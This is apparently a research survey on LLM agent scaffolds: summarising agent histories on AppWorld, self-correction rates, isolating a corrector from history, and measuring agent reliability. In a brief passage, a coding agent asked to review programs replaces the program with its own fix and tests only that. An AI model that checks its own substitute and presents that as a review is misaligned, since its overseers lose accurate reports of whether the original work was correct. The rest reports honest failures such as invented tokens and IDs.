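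For MiniMax-M3, OpenClaw's summary beat dropping old turns on the test set, though the two had been about level at a similar limit on the development tasks. Task difficulty probably explains the difference. Dropping turns still did better on easy test tasks (92.1% against 87.7%) and medium ones (69.8% against 66.7%), but far worse on hard ones (33.3% against 60.3%). Long tasks need more of the old data, and fetching it again uses up the agent's 50 steps.

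With Kimi, every summary except TRACE's did worse than dropping old turns. TRACE's instructions raised the average from 46.1% to 84.5%, although they kept the same headings as OpenClaw's and Min and colleagues had not tuned them for Kimi. OpenClaw's instructions come from a coding assistant and call for exact file paths, function names and error messages, but don't mention access tokens. Hermes's instructions forbid including tokens and passwords in the summary. This is sensible for security, but an AppWorld agent then has to find its token elsewhere or log in again.

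With Kimi, TRACE's result is also slightly better than the result with the full history. A summary cannot contain more information than the history it replaces, so the full history may have distracted the agent. The improvement could also come from advice about AppWorld in the TRACE instructions, such as where to look up the user's relatives and how to mark a task as complete. The agent's own prompt already covers most of this, but the summary repeats it close to the next action. Giving the same reminders to an agent with its full history would show whether the shorter text or the advice made the difference.

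### Why ACON's instructions did worse

ACON's instructions had improved GPT-4.1's results on the same 168 tasks, but MiniMax-M3 did worse with them than with OpenClaw's untuned instructions. Min and colleagues copied ACON's instructions word for word from Kang and colleagues' published code, and one line is wrong for this agent. It requires the summary to remind the agent that memory resets and that it must create its variables again. But according to the agent's AppWorld prompt, variables from earlier code remain available.

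An agent that follows the reminder copies long tokens and lists back into its code, which takes extra steps and makes errors more likely. Min and colleagues found the same mistake while developing TRACE. When a summary contained a wrong variable name and the code failed, the model that proposed new instructions often inferred that variables do not persist. They fixed this by giving that model the agent's prompt and instructing it to check for contradictions.

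The instructions may also have suited GPT-4.1 better than other models. In *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), Min, Wu and colleagues repeated ACON's procedure for the model they were testing, GPT-5.6 Luna. After the first round, the model averaged 81.2%, compared with 78.6% with the plain instructions. The second round, which had helped GPT-4.1, lowered the average to 77.0%.

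That paper also shows how unevenly summaries do harm. Let H be the agent's chance of success when it continues from the text before a summary, minus its chance when it continues from the summary, with no further summaries in either case. Then

loss from summarising = E[sum of H over all summaries in a run].

The equation holds because the agent behaves identically until the first summary, and each H measures how much one replacement changes its prospects. The paper estimates H for 197 summaries, using nine continuations from each version. Most summaries (151) made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps and only 11 lowered the chance of success by more than half. A small number of bad summaries therefore accounts for much of the damage. The smaller differences could be noise, given only nine continuations per version.

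Their method, PAIR, looks for those summaries and rewrites the relevant parts of the instructions. It raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average to 84.7%, about the same as the 84.1% with the full history. Total token use was also about the same, because the summariser and the four or five extra steps per task used about as many tokens as the summaries saved. Dropping old turns gave 53.2%, and on hard tasks the agent took 42.8 steps on average instead of 14.4.

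### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

If most of the harm comes from a few summaries, a scaffold could try to detect them during the run. This is hard because nobody knows yet what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the agent continue with its full history while the summariser works. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge, which is another call to the same model, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If not, the scaffold repairs the summary before the agent switches to it.

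In one of their examples, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the tests failed. In another, an agent was checking three people who might be the answer to a question, and the summary left out the correct one. About 90% of the failures they found were omissions of this kind.

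Qwen3.5-9B, a model close in size to Qwen3-8B, fixed between 20.4% and 23.4% of the SWE-bench bugs with ordinary summaries, depending on how often the summariser ran. With Slipstream it fixed between 29.2% and 30.8%. On difficult web searches the gains were only 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points across the two models tested. Letting the agent continue without checking the summary saved time but did not improve accuracy, so the gain comes from the check. Much smaller judge models, with two or three billion weights, worked nearly as well.

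The judge rejected only 5.4% to 8.5% of summaries on SWE-bench, but a run can contain several summaries, so the share of runs with a repair could be much higher. With five summaries and a 7% chance of rejection for each, about 30% of runs would include at least one repair, which makes a gain of up to nine points more plausible. Chen and colleagues compare Slipstream only with ordinary summaries, so their results do not show whether the agent would have done even better with its full history.

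In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) propose checking instead where each entry in a summary came from. They collected 29 sets of instructions for summarisers from widely used agent systems, and 21 of them require not only facts but also decisions or next steps, which the summariser has to work out itself. In 667 OpenClaw summaries from AppWorld, only 3.4% of the exact identifiers had no source in a tool output or an earlier summary, but 67.7% of the open to-do items had none.

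The agent cannot tell the two kinds of entry apart. In one task, the user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, changed to say that they "did not meditate" today. In the summary, this became a decision to leave meditation out. The agent deleted the line instead of changing its answer to no, and failed in two of three runs. Min and Chen used language models to trace 35 failed runs back to the action that went wrong. In 29 of those runs, the action carried out an entry in the summary, and 22 of these entries had no source. The models may have traced some runs incorrectly, and an agent might sometimes have made the same mistake without the entry.

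Their remedy is to delete entries without a source. A separate model, Jev, gives the probability that each entry came from a tool output or the previous summary, and the scaffold deletes those below 0.5. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench is a set of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | Full history | Summary | Pruned by Jev | Pruned by the agent's own model |
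|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% | 75.6% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% | 60.0% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 70.5% |

The last column is the most relevant to a design that uses one model in every role. In three of the four cases, letting the model prune its own summaries was worse than not pruning them. When asked the same questions repeatedly, the model changed its answer on 8.6% of entries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. Slipstream also used the agent's own model as the judge, but that judge could compare the summary with what the agent did afterwards.

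Entries without a source were correct almost as often as those with one (90.6% and 92.2%), so pruning does not work by removing false statements. It probably helps because the user's instruction stays in the input anyway, so a correct paraphrase adds little, while a wrong one can make the task fail. Pruning would be riskier in a long conversation, where some of the user's requests remain only in the summary.

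The two papers studied different tasks, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether summaries fail by leaving things out or by adding them. If a summary drops the right candidate, a web agent may never find it again. On AppWorld, the agent can fetch missing data, but it can't tell a wrong instruction from a right one by reading the summary.

### When to shorten a history

Summarising the history makes sense when it would otherwise overflow the context window. The scaffold would then have to cut it somewhere, and on hard AppWorld tasks a good summary is much better than dropping old turns. GPT-4.1's full history on AppWorld peaked at about 9,900 tokens on average, not counting the fixed prompt. With the prompt added, many runs would not fit into the 12,000-token window that McClendon and colleagues used at full precision. Most would fit into the 32,768-token window of their 4-bit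 version, unless the agent got stuck in a loop. Both versions start summarising at 6,000 tokens, so the 4-bit version often summarises a history it could have kept.

In that case a summary can help only by removing distractions. There is some evidence that this helps, such as ACON's gains on easy and medium tasks, but the strong models mostly did best, or tied for best, with their full history. A small model that repeats its failed calls has more to gain from having those calls removed. The three-role pipeline solved two more tasks with the summariser than without it, which is too few to show such a gain.

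Summaries do most harm when the agent needs an exact value or instruction. Ordinary code can protect both. The scaffold can keep the user's request in the input word for word, store tokens in variables and list the variable names in every prompt, so the model doesn't have to copy the request or the tokens. It can also wait longer before summarising, since Kang and colleagues found that lower thresholds led to more summaries and lower accuracy.

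Masking is an obvious alternative for AppWorld because it keeps the agent's code, including the variable names. McClendon and colleagues did not try it, and the AppWorld comparisons in *ACON* and TRACE also omit it. With a model as weak as Qwen3-8B, masking might work as well as the summariser without the extra model call, or it might leave so many failed calls in the input that the agent loops even more.

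## Can a model correct its own actions, and should it see the history?

A corrector repairs some wrong drafts and spoils some right ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it does each and on how good the drafts were. In the three-role pipeline, hiding the history from the corrector may prevent some mistakes, but it also hides facts that a good correction may need.

### When a second look helps

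Let p be the share of drafts that are right. The repair rate f is the share of wrong drafts that the corrector makes right, and the damage rate b is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. After the review, the share of right drafts is

p′ = p + (1 − p)f − pb.

The review helps if p′ is larger than p, which means that (1 − p)f must exceed pb. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)b gives

f / b > p / (1 − p).

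The right-hand side is the odds that a draft is correct. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) derives the same condition in another form, that revising does harm once p exceeds f/(f + b).

A corrector that repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 10% of right ones would break even when 75% of the agent's drafts are right (0.3/0.4). It would raise a weak agent from 20% right to 42%, but lower a strong agent from 90% to 84%. If it kept revising at the same rates, both agents would end up near 75%, where repairs and damage cancel out.

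In an extreme case, Prajapati and Mohite's second call on HumanEval ended at 66.5%, compared with 96.3% for a single call. It repaired four programs and broke 51, which implies that 156 of the 164 first drafts were correct. It therefore repaired half of the wrong programs and broke about a third of the correct ones. The ratio of these two rates, f/b, was about 1.5, but with drafts this good it had to be above 19.5 for the second call to raise accuracy.

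AppWorld success rates shouldn't go straight into the formula, because the corrector reviews single blocks of code, and most of an agent's blocks can be right even if it nearly always fails the task. The plain Qwen3-8B agent succeeds on 5.4% of tasks. Using that figure as p would wrongly suggest that f/b only has to exceed 0.06, which almost any corrector could manage. If a task took 15 blocks and all of them had to be right, about 82% of the agent's blocks would be right, and f/b would have to exceed 4.6. The real threshold is probably lower than 4.6, because an agent can recover from a bad block. McClendon and colleagues do not report p, f or b for their drafts, so we don't know how close their corrector came to the threshold.

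### Checking an answer without new information

Early results made self-correction look promising. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues found that specific comments helped more than generic ones. When the task was to make programs faster, the score was 27.5 with specific comments, 26.0 with generic ones and 24.8 with none. When the task was to rewrite a text to change its sentiment, the score was 43.2 with specific comments and 31.2 with generic ones.

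Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones. The same year, Theo Olausson and colleagues found that the quality of feedback limited how well models could repair code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that self-repair often has only a modest advantage, and sometimes none, over plain sampling that generates the same number of programs.

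Ryo Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and concluded that self-correction works mainly with reliable outside feedback, and that many positive reports relied on unfair evaluations. Some reported gains, for example, depended on access to the correct answers. A program that uses those answers to decide when to stop revising can never make a right answer wrong, so b is zero by design.

Newer models do better than this history suggests, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers without outside help. The tests included hard reasoning questions, expert-level exam questions, and logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. The rates in this table are calculated from the outcomes they report.

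| Model and test | Right before | f | b | f/b | p/(1−p) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logic puzzles | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 8.2 | 0.53 | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | over 100 | 3.7 | 92.7% |
| Gemini Pro, open reasoning questions | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | about 19 | 4.2 | 82.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 34.5% |
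| DeepSeek V3.1, expert questions | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 20.0% |

DeepSeek changed 63% of its right answers to the expert questions into wrong ones, but still improved overall because it had few right answers to begin with. The questions were multiple-choice, so many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses.

The results on logic puzzles, which are hard to solve but easy to check, are more encouraging. No model changed more than about 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Across types of reasoning question, self-correction helped more where answers were easier to check (correlation 0.65), though language models rated how easy they were to check. Stav and colleagues did not test code, and they did not compare self-correction with other uses of the same computation, such as a vote among sampled answers.

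Part of the AppWorld corrector's job resembles the logic puzzles. A model can check whether an argument name appears in the documentation even if it could not have written the call.

A revision prompt can also lead a model to make unnecessary changes. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### Damage to correct programs

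*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) measured this kind of damage for code. The paper replicates a study by Jin and Chen, who found that models rejected many more correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any fault. Farrag had six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, review short programs, 424 correct and 612 buggy.

The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain and fix the fault. They accepted about 1% of the buggy programs either way. For the buggy programs they rejected, 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. They also proposed 406 edits to correct programs, of which 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run.

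If a scaffold applied every proposed edit, these figures imply a repair rate of about 92% and a damage rate of about 2.8%. The break-even point would then be 97%, so the reviewer would improve almost any agent's code. This estimate is probably too optimistic for ordinary work, because most of the bugs were small changes planted in otherwise correct functions.

Farrag also found defects in 79 "correct" programs that had passed an audit, often because a reviewer had pointed them out. With corrected labels, the models rejected only 5.9% of the correct programs when asked for a fix. The edits they then proposed were more dangerous, however, and 28.9% of them did damage. Overall, the models damaged about 1.7% of the correct programs.

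The second call in Prajapati and Mohite's test broke a third of the correct programs, while these reviewers broke only 2% or 3%. This may be because the reviewers were far more recent models than Qwen2.5-7B, but they could also leave a program unchanged. Prajapati and Mohite's second call stopped breaking programs once they no longer required it to present a final function.

The AppWorld corrector has no such option, so it can approve a draft only by copying it out exactly. It would be easy to let it answer "keep" and have ordinary code run the original draft.

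### Test results, documentation and old error messages

New information should help because the corrector no longer has to guess whether the draft is wrong. It seems to help weak models most. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a Llama model with three billion weights solved 46.7% of the HumanEval problems on its own and 57.3% when it could revise its code after running it. A stronger coding model of the same size solved only six more of the 164 problems when it could do this, which could be chance. Using a different model for the repairs made no difference, so the benefit came from running the code.

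A model's prediction of what its code will do is a poor substitute for running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B and another model predicted their own programs' outputs and then revised the code. Without special training for this, both models' scores fell. They predicted the outputs poorly and did not use the resulting feedback.

Running code helps strong reviewers less. Farrag gave the six models the results of running the examples in each program's requirements. This lowered the share of correct programs they rejected by only 1.5 percentage points, and the effect could be zero with corrected labels. Perhaps these models could already work out what such short programs would return. Farrag also tried a coding agent that could run programs itself. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it first replaced the program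 with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was wrong.

Feedback does harm when it describes code other than the program being revised. Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B revise one wrong and one correct program for each of 27 programming tasks, five times per program, under several conditions.

| Information given to the model | Wrong programs repaired | Correct programs broken |
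|---|---|---|
| None | 126 of 135 | 10 of 135 |
| Neutral text of similar length | 119 of 135 | 17 of 135 |
| Results of running this program | 120 of 135 | 4 of 135 |
| Results of running the wrong program | Not tested | 34 of 135 |

When the model was given a report about the wrong program, it broke 25% of the correct programs, compared with 3% when the report was up to date. The difference is statistically significant even with only 27 tasks. In one task, the correct program shifted letters by 4 places, and the old report came from a version that shifted them by 12. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

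The AppWorld corrector can receive this kind of report, because its error message comes from the previous block. If the agent has already fixed the mistake, the message may lead the corrector to undo the fix. The risk may be smaller than in Gao and colleagues' test, where the prompt presented the old report as if it described the current program. Labelling the error message clearly, or including the code that caused it, might prevent most of the damage.

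Documentation doesn't have this problem, because it describes the endpoint rather than a particular attempt. It can still mislead a corrector that cannot meet all the documented requirements, as with the invented tokens, but it is probably the most useful part of the corrector's input. The fall in parameter failures on AppWorld is consistent with this.

Repeated revision can do harm even when the model sees up-to-date results. When Gao and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-7B to revise its programs three times, 82.0% were correct after the first revision, 67.3% after the second and 69.3% after the third. In 16% of the runs, the model found a correct program and then lost it. Some of this damage is avoidable. In their test on a separate set of correct programs, the same model broke five when it had up-to-date results, each time because it replied only that it was done and the scaffold treated the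 reply as a broken program.

### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also overlook a mistake because it is their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when a user made it, but ended its turn without correcting it when the claim was in its own reply.

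Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − A_own / A_user,

where A_own is the share of problems on which the model reaches the right answer after a mistake in its own reply, and A_user is the share when the mistake is in the user's message. A model that recovers from 60% of users' mistakes but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%.

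Tsui found that these models' training data contained almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting an error. The models could evidently still correct many of the mistakes, because adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the mistakes in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised this to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with thinking turned on.

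The effect is much smaller for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have been unable to recognise the rest, since a model often makes a mistake because it lacks the knowledge to avoid it.

The blind spot is a good reason to put the correction in a separate call, where the model receives the draft as input rather than as its own reply. The same message could also include the history, and the draft would still look like someone else's work, so the argument for hiding the history has to be that it misleads the corrector.

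### Does a fresh start help?

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, March 2026) tested that idea directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, which were a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were then inserted into each piece, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, and the F1 scores measure how well it found the errors.

| Review | What the reviewer received | F1, all | F1, code |
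|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | Whole conversation | 27.1 | 37.0 |
| Same session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7 | 31.9 |
| New session with the request | Original request and the text | 23.8 | 34.1 |
| New session | Only the text | 28.6 | 40.7 |

A review in a new session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26) or one in a new session that included the original request (p = 0.057). The paper's first version reported clear advantages over both of the latter, based on the first of three runs. Song later corrected this and left out one run of the same-session review because its records were unreliable.

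The model's reviews also differed in language, with the same-session ones in Korean and the new-session ones in English. The scoring program compared them all with Korean descriptions of the errors, so even the significant difference may not be due to the missing history alone.

For a corrector, the false alarms are more worrying than the ranking. In a new session, the model averaged 4.5 reported problems per piece, of which only 1.4 matched an inserted error. Some of the others may have been real errors, but a corrector that acted on all of them would change a lot of correct text. Song measured only whether the reviewer found the errors and did not test repairs.

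*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, May 2026) compares debate with self-correction, so it supports isolation less directly than it seems to. Ten copies of a small model answered difficult maths problems and exam questions, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate version, each copy received the other nine answers before revising. In the self-correction version, it received only its own previous answer.

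| Model and test | Single answer | Self-correction | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

Self-correction did better than debate in every row, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. On the maths problems, Qwen did better still (63.2%) when each copy received solutions to unrelated problems instead of the other copies' solutions to the same problem. Reading several wrong attempts at the same problem seems to make a model more likely to repeat them. Gumaan found something similar with failed tool calls.

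That partly supports hiding a long series of failed attempts from the corrector. But the copies were isolated only from one another, and each one still improved after receiving its own last answer. In the first round, only 39.7% of the maths problems got a correct answer from any of the ten Qwen copies, so the later revisions must have produced many new right answers. Part of that gain may come from extra room to reason, because the first prompt allowed at most four lines.

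### What isolation costs

A corrector without the history can repair some mistakes on AppWorld much better than others.

| Mistake in the draft | What the corrector needs | Is it in the corrector's input? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument name | Documentation | Yes |
| Missing access token | The token or the name of its variable | Only if the draft uses it elsewhere |
| Payment to the wrong person | The user's request and the right ID | No |
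| A call that has already failed several times | The earlier attempts | At most the last error message |

The history adds little when the model is correcting a wrong argument name, and it might mislead. If a token is missing or an ID is wrong, even a perfect model would have to leave the draft unchanged or look up the value.

Isolating the corrector from the history does not always break a loop either. If the agent writes the same faulty draft again and AppWorld has returned the same error, the corrector's input is identical to what it was one step earlier, and with greedy decoding its patch will normally be identical too. The corrector cannot detect that its patch has already failed unless its input includes the earlier attempts, though including them might lead it to repeat them.

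With the corrector, the agent completed only one fewer of the 63 hard tasks, a difference too small to show how much harm isolation does. If every hard task had a 1-in-63 chance of success with or without the corrector, the agent would fail all of them about 37% of the time. The invented tokens and user IDs are better evidence of harm, though McClendon and colleagues don't say how many runs contained them.

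### Passing on only verified values

McClendon and colleagues suggest a middle course, which they call selective history injection. The corrector would still not receive the conversation, but it would receive a list v of verified values, so its output would follow

π_θ(a′ | a, d, v),

where a is the draft and d the documentation, as before. They did not test this. They also mention a learned rule that would decide when to hide the history.

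On AppWorld, ordinary code could build most of the list from the IDs that API calls return and the names of variables that hold tokens. The corrector would then not need to invent a token, and the list would omit the failed calls that isolation is meant to hide.

This would not solve everything, because a genuine value can still be the wrong one. If v contains the IDs of twelve friends, the corrector needs the user's request to know which one to pay. The request is short and contains no failed attempts, so there is little reason to withhold it. Song's reviewers did no better with the original request than without it, but reviewing a tutorial depends much less on the request than choosing whom to pay does.

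Gao and colleagues tested a related idea on programming tasks. Their scaffold gave Qwen2.5-7B test results only from the current version of the program. It accepted a revision only if it passed further tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. The scaffold reduced the number of correct programs that the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but it also reduced the number of wrong programs that the model repaired from 100 of 135 to 93.

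That adds up to six more correct programs, but the stricter scaffold also finished fewer runs, and the number finished with a correct program fell from 219 to 211 of 270. All 13 breakages came from three tasks, so even the reduction in damage could be due to chance. The experiment also combined several rules, and it verified test results rather than tokens or IDs from a long history. It therefore gives little idea of how well selective history injection would work on AppWorld.

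A direct test would be fairly easy to run because AppWorld can restore a saved state, a feature Min and colleagues used to compare summaries with the text they replaced. One could save the state before each correction, then run the draft and the patch separately from that point. Repeating this for correctors given no history, verified values or the full history would give f and b for each, along with a count of invented tokens and IDs.

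## Does a higher success rate mean a more reliable agent?

Suppose two agents each complete 90% of the payments they attempt. One fails whenever the recipient has two accounts, and leaves the money where it is. The other fails at random and sometimes pays a stranger. Most people would trust only the first with their bank account, even though the two have the same success rate.

The success rate does not measure whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes to the task, or how much harm its failures cause.

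### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure all of these, and also whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They use twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What they measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, choice of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Effect of faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy with the change, divided by ordinary accuracy |
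| Predictability | Match between confidence and results (three measures) | The agent rates its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | A language model reads the runs |

The overall score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare disasters, but their safety score can also hide them. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a severe violation (severity 1) in 2% of runs scores 0.98, the same as one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 8% of runs.

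AppWorld already offers ways to measure some of this. Researchers can use its tests to count the failed runs that also made unwanted changes, and its scenario completion score measures whether an agent still succeeds when details of a task change. McClendon and colleagues report neither measure, so we do not know whether an invented user ID ever led to a wrong payment.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

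Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a lot. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same group maintains, allow a somewhat more favourable reading. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Their correlation is 0.92, so the more accurate agents are usually more reliable by this measure.

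Much of that correlation comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93. The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent that always claimed complete confidence would get a score equal to its accuracy, so this part of reliability can rise just because the agent succeeds more often. Consistency correlates with accuracy at only 0.54. The least accurate agent has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, because failing a task every time counts as consistent.

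Robustness results are also mixed. Most agents cope well with faulty tools, but one kept only about 76% of its accuracy when the instructions were reworded. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of desktop tasks in all three runs when nothing changed, but only 55.7% when two of the three runs had a slightly different-looking desktop.

### Why one greedy run cannot show consistency

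McClendon and colleagues ran each task once, so the observed success rate p on each task is either 0 or 1. The formula for outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², gives 1 in both cases, which means any agent would get a perfect consistency score.

The second run is still necessary with greedy decoding (temperature 0). *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three models with two scaffolds ten times on SWE-bench Verified, at temperature 0 and at each model's usual temperature. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B's score with one scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens, then chose to "search for" a piece of code in one run and "check" the source in the other. One run failed and the other succeeded.

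Greedy decoding can also lower the average. DeepSWE-Preview, a coding model trained from Qwen3-32B, fixed 31.4% of the bugs with sampling and 20.4% with greedy decoding. With the same scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored 16.4% either way. Decoding could therefore explain much or very little of the gap between the two published AppWorld baselines for Qwen3-8B, 5.4% and 14.97%.

The second baseline, from Cao and colleagues' ReMe experiments, puts a limit on how consistent the plain agent was. It solved 32.85% of tasks at least once in four runs. Let x be the percentage it solved all four times. Each task solved at least once contributes at least one success, and each task solved every time contributes three more, so

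4 × 14.97 ≥ 32.85 + 3x.

So x is at most 9.0% and could be far lower. For a user of this agent, about a third of tasks would sometimes work, and fewer than a tenth would work every time.

A scaffold could raise an agent's average success rate without making it more reliable. Suppose a plain agent always solves the same nine of AppWorld's 168 tasks and never solves the others. Three imaginary scaffolds each raise the expected number of successes to 15.

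| Agent | Tasks it can solve | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 always | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Scaffold X | 9 always, 24 with a 25% chance | 8.9% | 15.1% | 5.4% |
| Scaffold Y | 15 always | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Scaffold Z | 60 with a 25% chance | 8.9% | 24.4% | 0.1% |

Only Y makes the agent more reliable. X adds tasks that the agent usually fails, and Z ruins its performance on the nine tasks that used to work. A single run of each would typically give about 15 successes, as in the full-precision result on AppWorld.

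In real experiments, too, average success and repeated success can change by different amounts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports that clearer instructions significantly raised Kimi 2.5's average success rate, from 50.8% to 55.5%. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose only from 35.7% to 38.2%, which could be chance. Refining the agent's plans then raised the average by about one point and the share solved in all three runs by five. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on vague instructions, two models each solved 49.0% of one group of tasks at least once in three runs, but one solved 25.5% in all three runs and the other 31.3%.

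### Can a scaffold make a frozen model more consistent?

In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) provide the best evidence that a higher success rate can mean a more reliable agent. They read failed runs on command-line tasks and wrote rules for the mistakes they found. For example, an agent may start a server from its own session, check that it works and finish, which shuts the server down. A rule detects this mistake when the agent tries to stop, and prompts the agent to restart the server independently of that session and test it again.

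With GPT-5.6 Sol, the rules raised the number of tasks solved in both runs from 56 to 64 out of 87, but the number solved at least once rose only from 75 to 76. Nine tasks were newly solved in both runs and one no longer was, which gives a p-value of about 0.02 on a paired test. Two cheaper models gained three and five tasks.

However, Agarwal and Jain developed the rules on tasks from the same set, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller. The rules for Sol also raised its cost by 48%. Both researchers are founders of a company that develops this kind of software.

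They also tested whether the content of the rules mattered or only the interruption. On 14 tasks, with two attempts at each, GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 17 times with the rules and 11 times without them. It succeeded 10 times when the scaffold interrupted it at the same moments with a general request to review its work. With permanent instructions it succeeded 11 times when told to verify and 12 times when told to reconsider. The difference between the rules and the general request (p = 0.061) suggests, but does not establish, that specific information helps more than a request for review. This is encouraging for a corrector that receives documentation.

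More control does not always make an agent more consistent. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a scaffold that fixed the order of steps, forced the choice of tools and checked the output. The scaffold did not reliably make agents more reproducible, and in two cases the results got significantly worse. The remaining variation came mostly from a plan that the model wrote in free text. Requiring the plan to follow a checked format made the results almost perfectly repeatable.

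Repeated runs help to improve a scaffold as well as judge it. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for "flipping tasks", which the same model and scaffold sometimes solve and sometimes fail. The successful run shows that the model and scaffold can solve the task, and comparing it with the failed one helps to find what went wrong. McClendon and colleagues had only one run per task for each set-up, so they could not make this comparison.

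### Do results agree across scaffolds?

If one model beats another with a particular scaffold, it may not do so with a different one. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well model rankings agree when only the scaffold changes. They divided the variation in results into parts and calculated

ρ = (M + T/n) / (M + T/n + S + E/n).

M is the variation between models, T is how much their relative performance depends on the task, S is how much it depends on the scaffold, E is the remaining variation and n is the number of tasks. A value of ρ near 1 means that different scaffolds rank the models in almost the same order. If some models suit one scaffold much better than another, S is large and ρ falls.

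The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, and 0.151 on the web tasks of Online-Mind2Web. The 95% intervals are wide (0.631 to 0.947 and 0.004 to 0.577), partly because the data covered only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. More tasks would not solve this, since even an infinite number of similar tasks on Online-Mind2Web would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

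Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994). McClendon and colleagues also compared systems when they tested Qwen3-8B against DeepSeek-Coder 33B, because only Qwen3-8B had the pipeline. DeepSeek-Coder might have gained just as much from the pipeline.

Hardy and colleagues also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising the total. They estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. An agent can therefore gain and lose many tasks while its score stays the same, and someone who relies on one of the lost tasks is worse off.

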